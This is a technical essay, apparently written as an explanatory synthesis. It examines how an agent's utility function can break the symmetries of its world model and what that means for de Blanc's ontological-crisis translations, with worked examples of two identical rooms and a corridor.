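# Utility functions that do not respect the symmetries of their world model

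## World models, their symmetries and the utility functions defined on them

An agent that plans needs a world model and a utility function. The world model lists the states the agent thinks possible, how its actions change them, and what it observes in each. The utility function assigns each state a number for how desirable it is. Some world models contain exchangeable states, which can be swapped throughout the model without changing where actions lead, with what probabilities, or what the agent observes. Such a swap is a symmetry of the model. A utility function respects the symmetry if it gives exchangeable states equal value, but the usual definition of a utility function doesn't require this. For example, an agent can prefer one of two rooms even if its model treats them as alike in every respect.

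The preference causes trouble when the agent replaces its model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) called the general problem an "ontological crisis" ("ontology" is another word for a world model). The agent's goal is stated in terms of the old model's states, and the new model may not contain those states. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, lists these crises among the problems of building world models. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, gives a well-known example. Designers build an agent to make diamonds and write its goal in terms of carbon atoms, which are basic objects in its physics. Then the agent discovers nuclei. It ought to conclude that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along and continue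 making diamonds, but according to Arbital, nobody has a formula that would make it do so.

Carbon atoms behave differently from other atoms, so one can look for carbon in the new physics by looking for whatever behaves that way. This method can't distinguish two exchangeable states, because they behave identically.

### De Blanc's finite state model

De Blanc used a simple kind of world model, the finite state model. At each time step the agent acts, the world enters a hidden state, and the agent receives an observation. The new state depends, with some randomness, on the action and the previous state, while the observation depends only on the current state.

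With n states and s possible observations, the model consists of an n × n transition matrix Tˣ for each action x, and one s × n observation matrix A. Column j of Tˣ holds the probabilities of the next state when the agent does x in state j. Column j of A holds the probabilities of the observations in state j. If a column vector p holds the agent's beliefs about which state it is in, Tˣp holds its beliefs after doing x, and Ap holds its predictions of what it will observe. The utility function is a row vector u with one entry per state, so the product up is the expected utility of being in a state drawn from p. De Blanc keeps the actions and observations the same when the model changes, since they belong to the agent's body.

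De Blanc could have avoided the crisis by defining utility on observations, as in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent. AIXI maximises a reward signal that arrives through its inputs, and the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about the world. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and a signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. He defines utility on hidden states instead, which allows the utility function to favour one exchangeable state over another. A utility function on observations cannot do this, because the agent expects the same observations from both states whatever it does.

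### Automorphisms, orbits and invariance

A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere, and it shuffles the states of a model. An *automorphism*, or strict symmetry, is a permutation matrix that satisfies

PTˣ = TˣP for every action x, and AP = A.

The first condition means that shuffling the states and then acting gives the same result as acting and then shuffling. The second means that the shuffle doesn't change what the agent sees. The identity matrix, which leaves every state in place, is always an automorphism. The inverse of any automorphism and the product of any two are also automorphisms, so a model's automorphisms form a group.

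The *orbit* of a state is the set of states that the automorphisms map it to. A utility function is *invariant* if uP = u for every automorphism P or, equivalently, if it gives all states in the same orbit the same value.

Much current work rules out the mismatch by definition, because it requires a symmetry to preserve the reward. *MIRROR* (2026), a robotics paper, counts a decision problem as symmetric only if the transformation preserves the rewards, transitions and observations. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a transformation that preserves each of the three separately a "componentwise environment automorphism". *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) also includes rewards in its definition. Under any of these definitions, a robot that prefers one of two identical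 rooms has a problem with fewer symmetries. This convention is sensible for someone who takes the reward as given and wants to solve the problem faster, but it is the wrong one for asking whether the reward makes sense. De Blanc's separation of model and utility is a better starting point for that question.

The definitions differ in two other ways. Those in the literature allow a symmetry to exchange actions and observations as well as states, while the strict definition above holds actions and observations fixed. Treutlein and colleagues also require a symmetry to preserve the probabilities of the starting states, which de Blanc's model doesn't include. An automorphism in the strict sense therefore depends only on how the world works, and an agent may still assign different probabilities to starting states that the automorphism exchanges.

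### Two rooms that look alike

In a hypothetical example, a robot's world model contains a hall and two side rooms, a and b, which look the same from inside. The robot can stay where it is or move.

| State | What the robot sees | After "stay" | After "move" | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | hall | hall | a or b, probability 1/2 each | 0 |
| Room a | side room | a | hall | 1 |
| Room b | side room | b | hall | 0 |

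With the states in this order, the matrix for "stay" is the identity, and the matrix for "move" has the columns (0, 1/2, 1/2), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Let P swap a and b. Swapping the last two rows or the last two columns of the "move" matrix leaves it unchanged, so P commutes with it. P also commutes with the identity. The two rooms have the same column in A, so AP = A. The swap is therefore an automorphism, and the orbits are {hall} and {a, b}. But the utility function u = (0, 1, 0) is not invariant, because uP = (0, 0, 1).

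### Carrying the utility function to a new model

Suppose the robot now replaces its old model, O₀, with a new one, O₁. De Blanc builds a *translation* φ from the new model's states to the old model's states. The translation may be uncertain, so it gives each new state a probability distribution over old ones. This makes φ a matrix with a row for each old state and a column for each new one. The utility function for the new model is then uφ, which assigns each new state the expected utility of its old counterparts.

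He sets three requirements on φ:

1. The structure of the two models determines φ, and the way anyone has labelled the states is irrelevant.
2. If the two models are isomorphic, meaning identical up to a renaming of states, then φ is an isomorphism.
3. If the two models are nearly isomorphic, then φ is nearly an isomorphism.

De Blanc turns these into a procedure by borrowing bisimulation from computer science. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) traces the idea to work by Milner and Park on concurrent processes around 1980. Its probabilistic form is a relation between states, which treats two states as equivalent if nobody could tell them apart by the behaviour that follows from them. De Blanc uses the word for a relation between whole models. He adds a second map ψ, from old states to new ones, and asks how well each model can stand in for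 the other. The old model can predict the effect of action x in the new one by translating the new state into old ones with φ, applying the old matrix T₀ˣ, and translating the result back with ψ. The product ψT₀ˣφ should come close to T₁ˣ, and the same should hold in the other direction. The old model's predictions about observations, carried over by φ, should also match the new model's, and vice versa.

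He measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two probability distributions p and q this is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all outcomes. It is zero when the two agree, and it grows as q gives low probability to things that p makes likely. Writing D for the sum of the divergences over the columns of two matrices, the score to minimise is

Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

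The last two terms here differ from those in the paper's printed formula, which multiplies each observation matrix by a translation on both sides. The dimensions of those products do not match in general, so this version follows de Blanc's prose, which compares A₀ composed with φ to A₁.

### Two perfect translations that disagree

Suppose the robot gets a new model with a hall and two side rooms, c and d, that work exactly as a and b did. One translation sends c to a and d to b, and another sends c to b and d to a. Both are isomorphisms, so each reproduces every matrix exactly when its inverse is the return map, and scores a perfect 0. A natural compromise is the even mixture, which sends each of c and d to a or b with equal probability.

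| Translation | Utility of c | Utility of d | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| c to a, d to b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c to b, d to a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Even mixture | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 ln 2 ≈ 2.77 |

Only the "stay" action adds to the mixture's divergence. A robot that stays in room c is certain to be in c afterwards. But if we translate c into the old model, let the robot stay, and translate back, the prediction gives c and d probability 1/2 each. The divergence of this prediction from the certain one is ln 2. Summing over both rooms and both directions of simulation gives 4 ln 2, and no choice of return map lowers it. The "move" action adds nothing, because a robot in either room ends up in the hall and a robot in the hall is equally likely to end up in either room. Without the "stay" action, the mixture would also score 0, as would a mixture in any other proportion.

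Under de Blanc's score, the compromise does worse than two tied translations, which send the robot's one valued room to different places. De Blanc searched for translations by starting from random values and lowering the score step by step. Such a search would presumably end at one translation or the other depending on the starting values, so the robot's goal after the change of model would depend on chance.

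De Blanc does not discuss this case. In his worked example, an agent believes that a corridor has four positions, but it turns out to have five. The example contains no exchangeable states.

The same tie occurs for any old model with an automorphism P, any new model, and any pair of maps φ and ψ. Replacing φ by Pφ and ψ by ψP⁻¹ turns the prediction ψT₀ˣφ into ψP⁻¹T₀ˣPφ, which is the same matrix because P commutes with T₀ˣ. A₀Pφ also equals A₀φ, because A₀P = A₀. In the two remaining terms, the replacement reorders the entries of both matrices in the same way, so the divergence does not change. The new pair therefore has the same score as the old pair, but the translated utility function has changed from uφ to uPφ. When φ is an isomorphism, these two agree only if uP = u. Every isomorphism gives an invariant utility function the same translation, but a utility function that is not invariant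 has different translations with the same score.

In the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter objected that the choice of the Kullback–Leibler divergence was unmotivated and that its value depends on which distribution comes first. That is fair, and another measure would give the mixture a penalty other than 4 ln 2. But the tie would remain under any measure that does not depend on the order in which the states are listed.

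The first two requirements conflict even before anyone defines a score. Suppose a rule takes the two models and returns a φ without using the labels. If we swap the names of a and b in the old model, the rule should return the same translation with the names swapped, Pφ. But the swap leaves the old model's matrices unchanged, so the rule must also return φ. Hence Pφ = φ, which means that φ sends every new state to a and to b with equal probability, and no isomorphism does that. A rule that obeys the first requirement must therefore break the second whenever the old model has an automorphism other than the identity. It can carry over only the average of u over each orbit (the group average), so the robot's preference for a is lost.

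This argument uses only the symmetry of the old model, so making the new model richer does not preserve the preference. Even if the robot learns that c has a window and d does not, the old model contains nothing to compare the window with.

The tie depends on the symmetry being exact. Let "move" lead from the hall to a with probability 0.7 and to b with probability 0.3, and give c and d the same probabilities, respectively. The rooms are still bisimilar, since they look the same and both lead back to the hall, but the swap is no longer an automorphism. The translation that matches the probabilities scores 0 and the other scores about 0.68. De Blanc's method now chooses between them because of a difference that the robot could never observe. It is doubtful that this is a good reason to call c the valued room, but it is at least based on the model's structure.

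### Where the missing information would have to come from

De Blanc anticipates the objection that nobody replaces a model with a renamed copy of itself. He answers that his second requirement is a special case of the third, which plainly matters because two models of one reality should resemble each other. A more direct answer is that an agent that retrains its world model from scratch should expect its states in an arbitrary order, because an agent learning from data has no access to the old names. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (Zhang, Amin and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds on how far a model fitted to an agent's actions and observations can lie from the true one. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is essentially de Blanc's kind of model with rewards attached.) These bounds hold up to a permutation of the hidden states, and no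 method could do better, since renaming the states does not change the probability of any data.

Usually one can undo the shuffle by comparing how the states behave, but this does not work for the two rooms. The robot's model has more states than observations. For such models, Zhang and colleagues assume that any two states differ by some minimum amount in their observation probabilities. Rooms a and b have identical observation probabilities, so the guarantee does not cover them.

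Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, reach a similar limit by a different argument. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about what they will observe but explain them with different hidden variables, and ask when the first agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever the second agent's model is. They find that the variable must account for all the dependence between the observations, and that each observation alone must be enough to determine it. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium qualifies, because one can measure it from any sizeable part of the gas. "Which side room the robot is in" fails, because no observation carries any information about it. A second agent could predict everything the robot sees with a model that has a hall and only one side room, and that model cannot express the robot's preference about which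 side room it is in.

The same difficulty arises in game theory as a coordination problem. Treutlein and colleagues describe a game in which two agents each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they get a reward of 1 for any of the first nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they get nothing. Agents who share no labels for the levers cannot agree on one of the nine, so they do best to pull the tenth, which gives a smaller reward but is the only one of its kind. The even mixture of translations is like the tenth lever in that it scores worse than either isomorphism but is the one that anybody could single out without labels.

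Choosing between the isomorphisms therefore requires information that neither model's structure contains, such as a record that the robot was in a when the new model came into use and that the new model places it in c, or the designer's statement of which room was meant. Whether such information is worth looking for depends on why the utility function distinguished the rooms, and there are three possible explanations. The labels a and b may stand for nothing in the world, so that the utility function depends on a feature of the notation. The rooms may differ in some way that matters but that the model leaves out. Or the source of the utility function, whether a designer, a training process or the agent's own past, may have specified it wrongly, for instance by entering a 1 for only one room when both should have had it.

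## Which symmetries a utility function should respect

These explanations are worth considering only when the states are exchangeable, and most symmetries don't make them exchangeable. A utility function can fail to respect a symmetry of its model and still be a good goal, and De Blanc's corridor is a simple example of this.

### Wanting the right end of a corridor

De Blanc's agent stands in a corridor with four places, numbered 1 to 4 from the left. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end, it stays where it is. It sees "left end" at place 1, "right end" at place 4, and "neither end" at places 2 and 3. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility function is u = (0, 0, 0, 1).

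Let P be the reflection of the corridor, which exchanges place 1 with place 4 and place 2 with place 3. The goal doesn't respect P, because uP = (1, 0, 0, 0), the goal of standing at the left end. P isn't an automorphism either, because starting from place 2, moving left and then reflecting leads to place 4, while reflecting and then moving left leads back to place 2. Reflection also changes what the agent sees at the two ends.

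To preserve the model, we have to exchange the actions and the observations as well. If Q is the matrix that exchanges the observations "left end" and "right end", then

PTᴸ = TᴿP, PTᴿ = TᴸP and AP = QA.

The first equation means that moving left and then reflecting gives the same result as reflecting and then moving right. A *relabelling symmetry* is a permutation of states that preserves the model only if actions are also swapped in this way.

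The corridor has no strict symmetry apart from the identity. An automorphism must fix place 1, the only place where moving left changes nothing. The other places lie one, two and three steps to its right, so the automorphism must fix them too. Each place is therefore its own orbit, and every utility function on the corridor is invariant in the strict sense. If we allow relabelling, the reflection also preserves the model, but the other 22 of the 24 permutations of the four places still do not.

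The goal also stays in place when the model changes. When de Blanc ran his search for a translation between this corridor and one with five places, the best of ten results mapped the new right end to the old right end, so the translated utility function was 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Only the middle place was ambiguous, and the translation split it almost evenly between the old places 2 and 3. With the two side rooms, a second translation scored just as well and moved the goal. Here the mirror image of the best translation has infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence, because it predicts "left end" with certainty where the agent sees "right end".

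This works because de Blanc keeps the actions and observations fixed, and a relabelling symmetry is harmless only as long as something fixes the labels. He leaves open what should happen when an agent gets new sensors or motors. Suppose the agent gets a new body with two motors and three sensor signals, and nobody records which of them correspond to the old ones. The new corridor then matches the old one equally well in either direction, so "the right end" becomes as ambiguous as "room a".

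Relabelling symmetries are common in robotics. In CartPole, a standard test problem, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and mirroring the direction in which the pole falls also mirrors the push needed. *MIRROR* gives the example of a drawer: rotating it changes both how it looks to a fixed camera and the direction in which the robot has to pull. Someone can reasonably ask a robot to open the left of two matching drawers, even though the request breaks a symmetry of this kind.

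### Three kinds of transformation

Ismael and van Fraassen, in *Symmetry as a guide to superfluous theoretical structure*, draw the same distinction for theories in physics. They ask when a theory has surplus structure, meaning differences between representations that don't correspond to any difference in what is represented. They describe a theory as a set of conceivable worlds together with laws that select the physically possible ones. Each world is a whole history, whereas de Blanc's states are momentary. Some features of a world are qualitative, by which they mean that people can perceive them directly, as they do colour or texture.

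They then sort transformations of worlds by what they preserve. A transformation that preserves the qualities but not the laws turns some possible world into an impossible one that looks just like it. One that preserves the laws but not the qualities turns possible worlds into other possible worlds that look different. Neither kind gives any reason to think that two worlds are really one. Only a transformation that preserves both the laws and the qualities suggests surplus structure.

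Their example of a transformation that preserves only the laws is a toy theory with exactly three objects, each either a black triangle or an orange square. The four possible worlds contain 0, 1, 2 or 3 black triangles. (The printed law, "Either everything is a black triangle, or everything is an orange square", would allow only two worlds, but they count four, so they presumably mean each object separately.) Swapping triangles with squares and black with orange preserves the laws but turns a world with one black triangle into a world with two. A collector can want as many black triangles as possible without being confused, even though his utility function violates this symmetry.

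The classification also applies to agents if we replace laws with transition probabilities, qualities with what the agent sees and does, and worlds with histories of states, actions and observations. We apply a permutation of states to a history by applying it to each state in the history.

| Transformation | What the agent sees and does | Transition probabilities | Suggests surplus structure? |
|---|---|---|---|
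| Swap places 2 and 3 of the corridor | preserved | not preserved | no |
| Reflect the corridor | not preserved | preserved, with the actions exchanged | no |
| Swap the two side rooms | preserved | preserved | yes |

Places 2 and 3 look alike, but place 2 is one step from the left end and place 3 is two steps from it, so the agent can have a good reason to prefer one of them. A strict symmetry, such as swapping the side rooms, belongs in the last row because it turns each history into an equally probable one with the same actions and observations, if we also swap the starting state. Relabelling symmetries belong in the middle row, and a utility function doesn't have to respect them.

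The agent's own actions have to count among the qualities. Suppose both ends of the corridor looked the same. Reflection would then leave everything the agent sees unchanged, but an agent at one end could still tell which end it was at by moving left. If the view stayed the same, it would be at the left end. So wanting to be at the right end would still be reasonable.

### The empty bucket

In that version of the corridor, the two ends differ in a way that the agent cannot see until it acts. Ismael and van Fraassen discuss a similar case from physics. One Newtonian world contains only an empty rotating bucket, and another contains the same bucket at rest. The two worlds look the same, and both obey Newton's laws. Swapping them and leaving every other world alone preserves both the laws and the qualities. Read literally, the criterion would make the rotation surplus structure.

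They reject this conclusion because putting water in the bucket would make the difference visible. A difference counts as idle only if it has no "potential qualitative effects", that is, no visible effects in any circumstance that the laws allow. They also point out that a theory that treated the two worlds as one would still have worlds with spinning buckets full of water but none with empty spinning buckets. It would be hard to say what the world is made of according to such a theory.

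The definition of an automorphism already covers potential effects, at least those that the agent can bring about. Suppose the agent does x and then y, starting from a state that P has moved. Since P commutes with every transition matrix and AP = A,

ATʸTˣP = ATʸPTˣ = APTʸTˣ = ATʸTˣ.

The same steps work for any sequence of actions, so no course of action leads the agent to expect different observations from two exchangeable states.

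This guarantee covers only the actions in the model. For example, an agent might be able only to look at a bucket and wait. In its model, "empty and rotating" and "empty and at rest" are exchangeable. If the model also includes the action "pour in water", the first state leads to a curved water surface and the second to a flat one. Swapping the two states is then no longer an automorphism, and the agent can sensibly prefer one to the other. Whether two states are exchangeable therefore depends on the actions in the model, and a strict symmetry may exist only because the model includes few of them.

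The strict test can also miss a suspicious preference. When the robot was more likely to reach one side room than the other, swapping the rooms was no longer an automorphism, but the robot still couldn't find out which room it was in. By the standard of potential effects, its preference for room a is no better founded than before. A strict symmetry is a good reason to ask what a preference is based on, but the lack of one doesn't show that the preference is well founded.

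### Why preserving the laws is not enough

Requiring a utility function to respect every transformation that preserves the laws would be too strong. *Symmetry and Equivalence* (Belot 2013) explains why in the case of physics. A transformation that swaps any two histories a theory allows, and leaves all the others alone, turns allowed histories into allowed histories, so it preserves the laws in the most basic sense. If every such transformation is a symmetry, and histories related by a symmetry are physically equivalent, then all the histories the theory allows are equivalent, and the theory cannot distinguish between any of the systems it describes.

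Belot calls this notion of symmetry the "Fruitless Definition". It makes the number of symmetries depend only on the number of solutions, although physicists learn a lot from some theories having many more symmetries than others. Allowing only smooth transformations hardly helps. For three particles moving under gravity, Belot expects that for any two solutions, some smooth transformation will still take one to the other. Ismael and van Fraassen likewise note that treating all worlds related by law-preserving transformations as the same world would leave only one possible world.

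If any two possible histories can be swapped, a utility function that respects every swap must give all possible histories the same value. An agent with such a utility function would have no reason to do anything. The collector, for example, would have to be indifferent between no black triangles and three.

Automorphisms avoid this because they have to preserve much more than the set of possible histories. An automorphism applies the same permutation to the states at every time step and has to preserve every transition probability, so it can't swap two histories and leave all the others unchanged.

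Belot considers several stricter definitions of symmetry from mathematics and physics and argues that none of them satisfactorily matches physical equivalence. If he is right, we shouldn't expect to learn from the mathematics alone which states are really the same. Ismael and van Fraassen add a condition from outside the mathematics, that the two worlds agree in what people can perceive. The equation AP = A is the corresponding condition for an agent. De Blanc's model has the advantage of specifying from the start what the agent can observe, whereas in physics this is often contested.

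### Symmetries defined with and without the reward

Reinforcement learning has a large literature on symmetry, but its usual definition is of little help in judging a utility function. The standard setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP, in which the agent sees the state directly and receives a reward for each action it takes in each state. Van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, define an MDP with symmetries by two conditions. If a symmetry sends state s to gs and action a to ga, then

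R(s, a) = R(gs, ga) and T(s′ | s, a) = T(gs′ | gs, ga).

Here R is the reward and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. *Reinforcement Learning Using known Invariances* (2025) uses the same two conditions. When both hold, an agent can apply what it learns about one situation to every situation the symmetry relates to it. Van der Pol and colleagues build such symmetries into neural networks, which learn faster as a result on CartPole, a grid world and the video game Pong.

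Under this definition, as noted earlier, an asymmetric reward removes the symmetry instead of violating it, which leaves nothing to diagnose.

*On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano, 2026) gives an example in which three places, x₁, x₂ and x₃, form a ring, and the agent can move left or right around it. The agent should keep returning to x₂, so the reward is 0 for a move into x₂ and −1 for any other move. The paper uses one symmetry, which swaps x₁ with x₃ and left with right, to shrink the problem from three states to two.

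Without the reward, the ring has six symmetries. Three are rotations, including the identity, which keep left moves left and right moves right. The other three are reflections, which each fix one place, swap the other two, and exchange left and right. The symmetries that leave the reward for visiting x₂ unchanged, called its *stabiliser*, are the identity and the reflection that fixes x₂.

Whether wanting x₂ is odd depends on what the agent sees. If it can tell the three places apart, as an MDP assumes, then a rotation changes its observations, and wanting x₂ is no odder than wanting the right end of a corridor. If the three places look the same to it, the rotations are strict symmetries, the places form a single orbit, and only the label x₂ distinguishes the valued place from the others. A definition of symmetry that includes the reward gives the same two symmetries in both cases, so to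 tell the cases apart we also need to know which symmetries the reward breaks.

Ismael and van Fraassen make a similar objection to Belot, who had suggested counting as symmetries only transformations that preserve the structure defining a theory's dynamics. They consider this legitimate, but object that we can then no longer use symmetry to find out how much of that structure the theory needs. Building the reward into the definition of symmetry similarly limits what we can learn about the reward from its symmetries.

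Some methods go further and use the reward to find the symmetries. *Symmetry Learning for Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proposes deducing an environment's symmetry from its reward structure, by recording the sequences of rewards that follow different states and actions. A robot that stays in room a would collect 1, 1, 1 and so on, while in room b it would collect only zeros. The method would therefore treat the rooms as different without checking whether their rewards should differ. *MIRROR* relies less on the reward. It learns how to transform observations and actions by trying to make transformed records of experience indistinguishable from real ones. Each record includes the reward, which the transformation leaves unchanged. If the reward is higher on one side, a transformation that swaps the sides will produce records that don't match the real ones, and training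 will penalize it.

In *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) observe that real environments are almost never perfectly symmetric, because the dynamics, the limits of the motors and the design of the reward all disturb the symmetry. They measure how far the reward and the transition probabilities each depart from a symmetric version of the problem, and count the symmetry as broken wherever either departure is greater than zero. Their aim is to stop a learning algorithm from relying on a symmetry that doesn't hold, so they don't need to know which of the two broke it. Anyone judging a reward does need to know. An obstacle that blocks a robot on one side is a fact about the world, but if the transition probabilities are exactly symmetric and only the rewards differ, the asymmetry comes from whoever or whatever set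 the reward. Because the two departures are measured separately, one can use the paper's definitions to identify these cases.

Another possibility is to start without a reward. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) first describes the environment by its states, actions and transitions, and introduces a symmetry group based on prior knowledge that the task has rotational symmetry. It then assumes, without testing, that the reward used in training is invariant under this group. Introducing the symmetry group before the reward is the right order.

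*Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes* (Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel, 2021) tests for symmetries of the dynamics alone, dropping the usual condition on the reward. An expert proposes a transformation, such as the CartPole flip, which reverses the signs of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and swaps the two pushes. For deterministic problems with finitely many states, the procedure estimates the transition probabilities from a batch of recorded transitions. It then transforms every transition and computes the share of the results that the estimated model predicts with certainty. If that share exceeds a chosen threshold, the procedure accepts the symmetry and adds the transformed transitions to the data. For continuous problems, it estimates a probability density instead and checks whether enough of the transformed transitions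 fall where the density is reasonably high.

Angelotti and colleagues want to learn dynamics from less data, but with two changes their test is also a sensible first step in examining a utility function. First, to find strict symmetries, we must hold the actions and observations fixed, which would exclude the CartPole flip. Second, we must test the model itself, by checking whether a proposed P is an automorphism, because the agent's own records would look the same if two exchangeable rooms had traded places. We bring in the utility function only after this check, by comparing uP with u.

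Someone still has to propose P. For the two rooms, one can try the swap, but Angelotti and colleagues cite a result by Narayanamurthy and Ravindran that finding all the symmetries of a discrete MDP automatically is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic. No known algorithm solves that problem quickly in every case.

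## Measuring an asymmetry and telling when it changes choices

The search for symmetries is often fast in practice. *Exploiting Symmetries in POMDPs for Point-Based Algorithms* represents a POMDP as a graph and looks for permutations that preserve the graph. The search was quick in the paper's experiments because few pairs of nodes are connected. *Abstraction Using Symmetries in Markov Decision* does the same for MDPs with NAutY, a program for comparing graphs. Such a search can also return symmetries that exchange actions or observations. To find only the strict ones, we can give each action and observation its own colour and accept only permutations that preserve colours.

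In a small model, we can narrow the search by hand. Exchangeable states look the same, so we first group the states by their columns in A. We then split any group whose members lead to the other groups with different probabilities, and repeat until nothing splits. States that end up in different groups are not exchangeable. States in the same group may or may not be, so we still have to check whether PTˣ = TˣP. (The side rooms that "move" reached with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 would stay in one group but fail this check.)

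We rarely need to list the whole group. A building with twenty interchangeable rooms has 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ automorphisms, but nineteen swaps of neighbouring rooms are enough to show that all the rooms form a single orbit.

### Splitting the utility function

Once we have the orbits, we compare the utilities within each one. If they differ anywhere, we can split the utility function into a part that respects the symmetries and a part that doesn't. The first part is the *group average*,

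ū = (1/|G|) Σ uP,

where the sum runs over all automorphisms P and |G| is their number. *Group Averaging for Physics Applications* (2025) calls this operation the Reynolds operator. The automorphisms carry a state to each member of its orbit equally often, so ū simply gives every state the mean utility of its orbit. The remainder, v = u − ū, is the *asymmetric part*, and it sums to zero over every orbit.

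| State | Utility u | Group average ū | Asymmetric part v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Room a | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Room b | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) proves that such a split always exists, that the two parts are orthogonal, and that the average is the closest invariant function in the least-squares sense. The parts are orthogonal here because, when we multiply ū and v state by state and add up the results, each orbit contributes its mean utility times the sum of v over that orbit, which is zero. The squared sizes of the two parts therefore add up to the squared size of u, which for the two rooms is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

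We can measure the asymmetry by the share of the variance of u that lies within orbits, which doesn't change if we rescale u or add a constant. For the robot, the variance over the three states is 2/9, of which 1/6 lies within orbits, so the share is 3/4. The size of v also measures the asymmetry, but it means little by itself because a utility function has no natural unit. *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-based Regularisation* (2026) uses the squared size of the corresponding part of a neural network as a penalty during training, and *Exact Symmetry as Algebra* (2026) measures a model's inconsistency by the variance of its outputs across an orbit. Both measures would have the same problem if applied to a utility function.

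In a model with thousands of states, the share could be tiny even though one pair of exchangeable states has very different utilities, so we should also record the largest utility gap within any orbit and where it occurs. If we weight states by how often the agent visits them, Elesedy and Zaidi's result applies only if exchangeable states get the same weight.

### Why the asymmetry can be idle

A large asymmetry may have no effect on what the agent does. Suppose the agent's belief p is symmetric, meaning that Pp = p for every automorphism P. Exchangeable states then have equal probability.

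1. **The agent acts.** After action x its belief is Tˣp. Since P commutes with Tˣ, PTˣp = TˣPp = Tˣp, so the new belief is also symmetric.
2. **The agent observes something.** It multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of that observation in the state, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Because AP = A, exchangeable states have the same probability of producing the observation. Their probabilities were equal before the update, so they are equal after it.
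3. **This repeats.** Nothing else changes the belief, so a belief that starts out symmetric remains symmetric after any sequence of actions and observations.
4. **We evaluate the belief.** Since Pp = p, we have up = uPp for every P. Averaging the right-hand side over all the automorphisms gives up = ūp.

The expected utility at any moment is thus the same under u and ū. A policy chooses actions based on past actions and observations, perhaps with some randomness, so it can only lead to symmetric beliefs. Summed over time steps, with or without discounting, each policy's expected utility is the same under both functions, so they rank all policies identically.

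Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, prove the first three steps for a wider class of symmetries. They show that if we transform every action and observation in a history, the transformed state is as probable given the new history as the original state was given the old one. A strict symmetry leaves the history unchanged, so exchangeable states must be equally probable. This part of the proof doesn't use the symmetric reward that their definition of a symmetric problem requires, but it does use the symmetric starting belief. Their learning agents keep a running memory instead of an explicit belief, and the memory starts at zero to meet this condition.

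In the two-room example, suppose the robot starts in the hall and moves. Its belief is then (0, 1/2, 1/2), and seeing a side room doesn't change it. If the robot stays there, it expects a utility of 1/2 per step under u, because it is in room a with probability 1/2, and 1/2 per step under ū, because both rooms are worth 1/2. If it keeps moving in and out, it expects an average of 1/4 per step under either function.

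The robot could plan with a smaller model. *Reinforcement Learning Using known Invariances* points out that when a symmetry leaves actions fixed, the problem reduces to one whose states are the orbits. Here, the smaller model has a hall worth 0 and a single side room worth 1/2.

The argument also applies to goals about whole histories, provided we average over whole histories. Suppose the robot starts in the hall and wants to have visited room a at least once within three steps. If it moves once and then stays twice, it succeeds with probability 1/2. If it moves three times, it enters a side room twice and succeeds with probability 3/4. Averaging this goal with its mirror image gives 1/2 for having visited a and 1/2 for having visited b, and the two plans again score 1/2 and 3/4. Averaging state by state would not work, because the goal isn't a sum of utilities of states.

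### When the asymmetry matters

For beliefs that aren't symmetric, we can split the belief in the same way as the utility function. If p̄ is the belief that gives each state the mean probability of its orbit, then

up = ūp̄ + v(p − p̄).

The other two products vanish because of orthogonality. The second term is the whole effect of the asymmetry, and it is zero unless both the utility function and the belief are asymmetric.

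The designer might, for instance, tell the robot that it is starting in a side room, probably room b, so that its belief is (0, 0.1, 0.9). Under ū the robot should stay, since 1/2 a step is the most it can get. Under u, staying is worth only 0.1 a step. Going out and back in uses up one step in the hall, but each step after that is worth 1/2, so the robot should leave if it has at least two steps left. The robot's observations could never have produced this belief and can't correct it if the designer was wrong. The effect ends as soon as the robot reaches the hall, because its belief is then symmetric again.

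The asymmetry also matters if the robot learns to tell the rooms apart. With a camera that can read a sign in each room, the robot could leave room b whenever it ended up there and stay in room a. Under u, it would get a long-run average utility of nearly 1 per step, so it should be willing to give up almost 1/2 per step for the camera. Under ū, the camera has no value. The proof no longer applies because the swap isn't an automorphism when the robot has the camera.

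Finally, the asymmetry can matter when the robot translates its utility function to a new model. De Blanc's score left a tie between mapping the valued room to c and mapping it to d. As long as c and d are exchangeable and the robot's belief is symmetric, the choice of translation makes no difference, because being in a side room is worth 1/2 a step under either one. But if the robot can tell c from d in the new model, it will go to a different room under each translation.

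### Different numbers and different preferences

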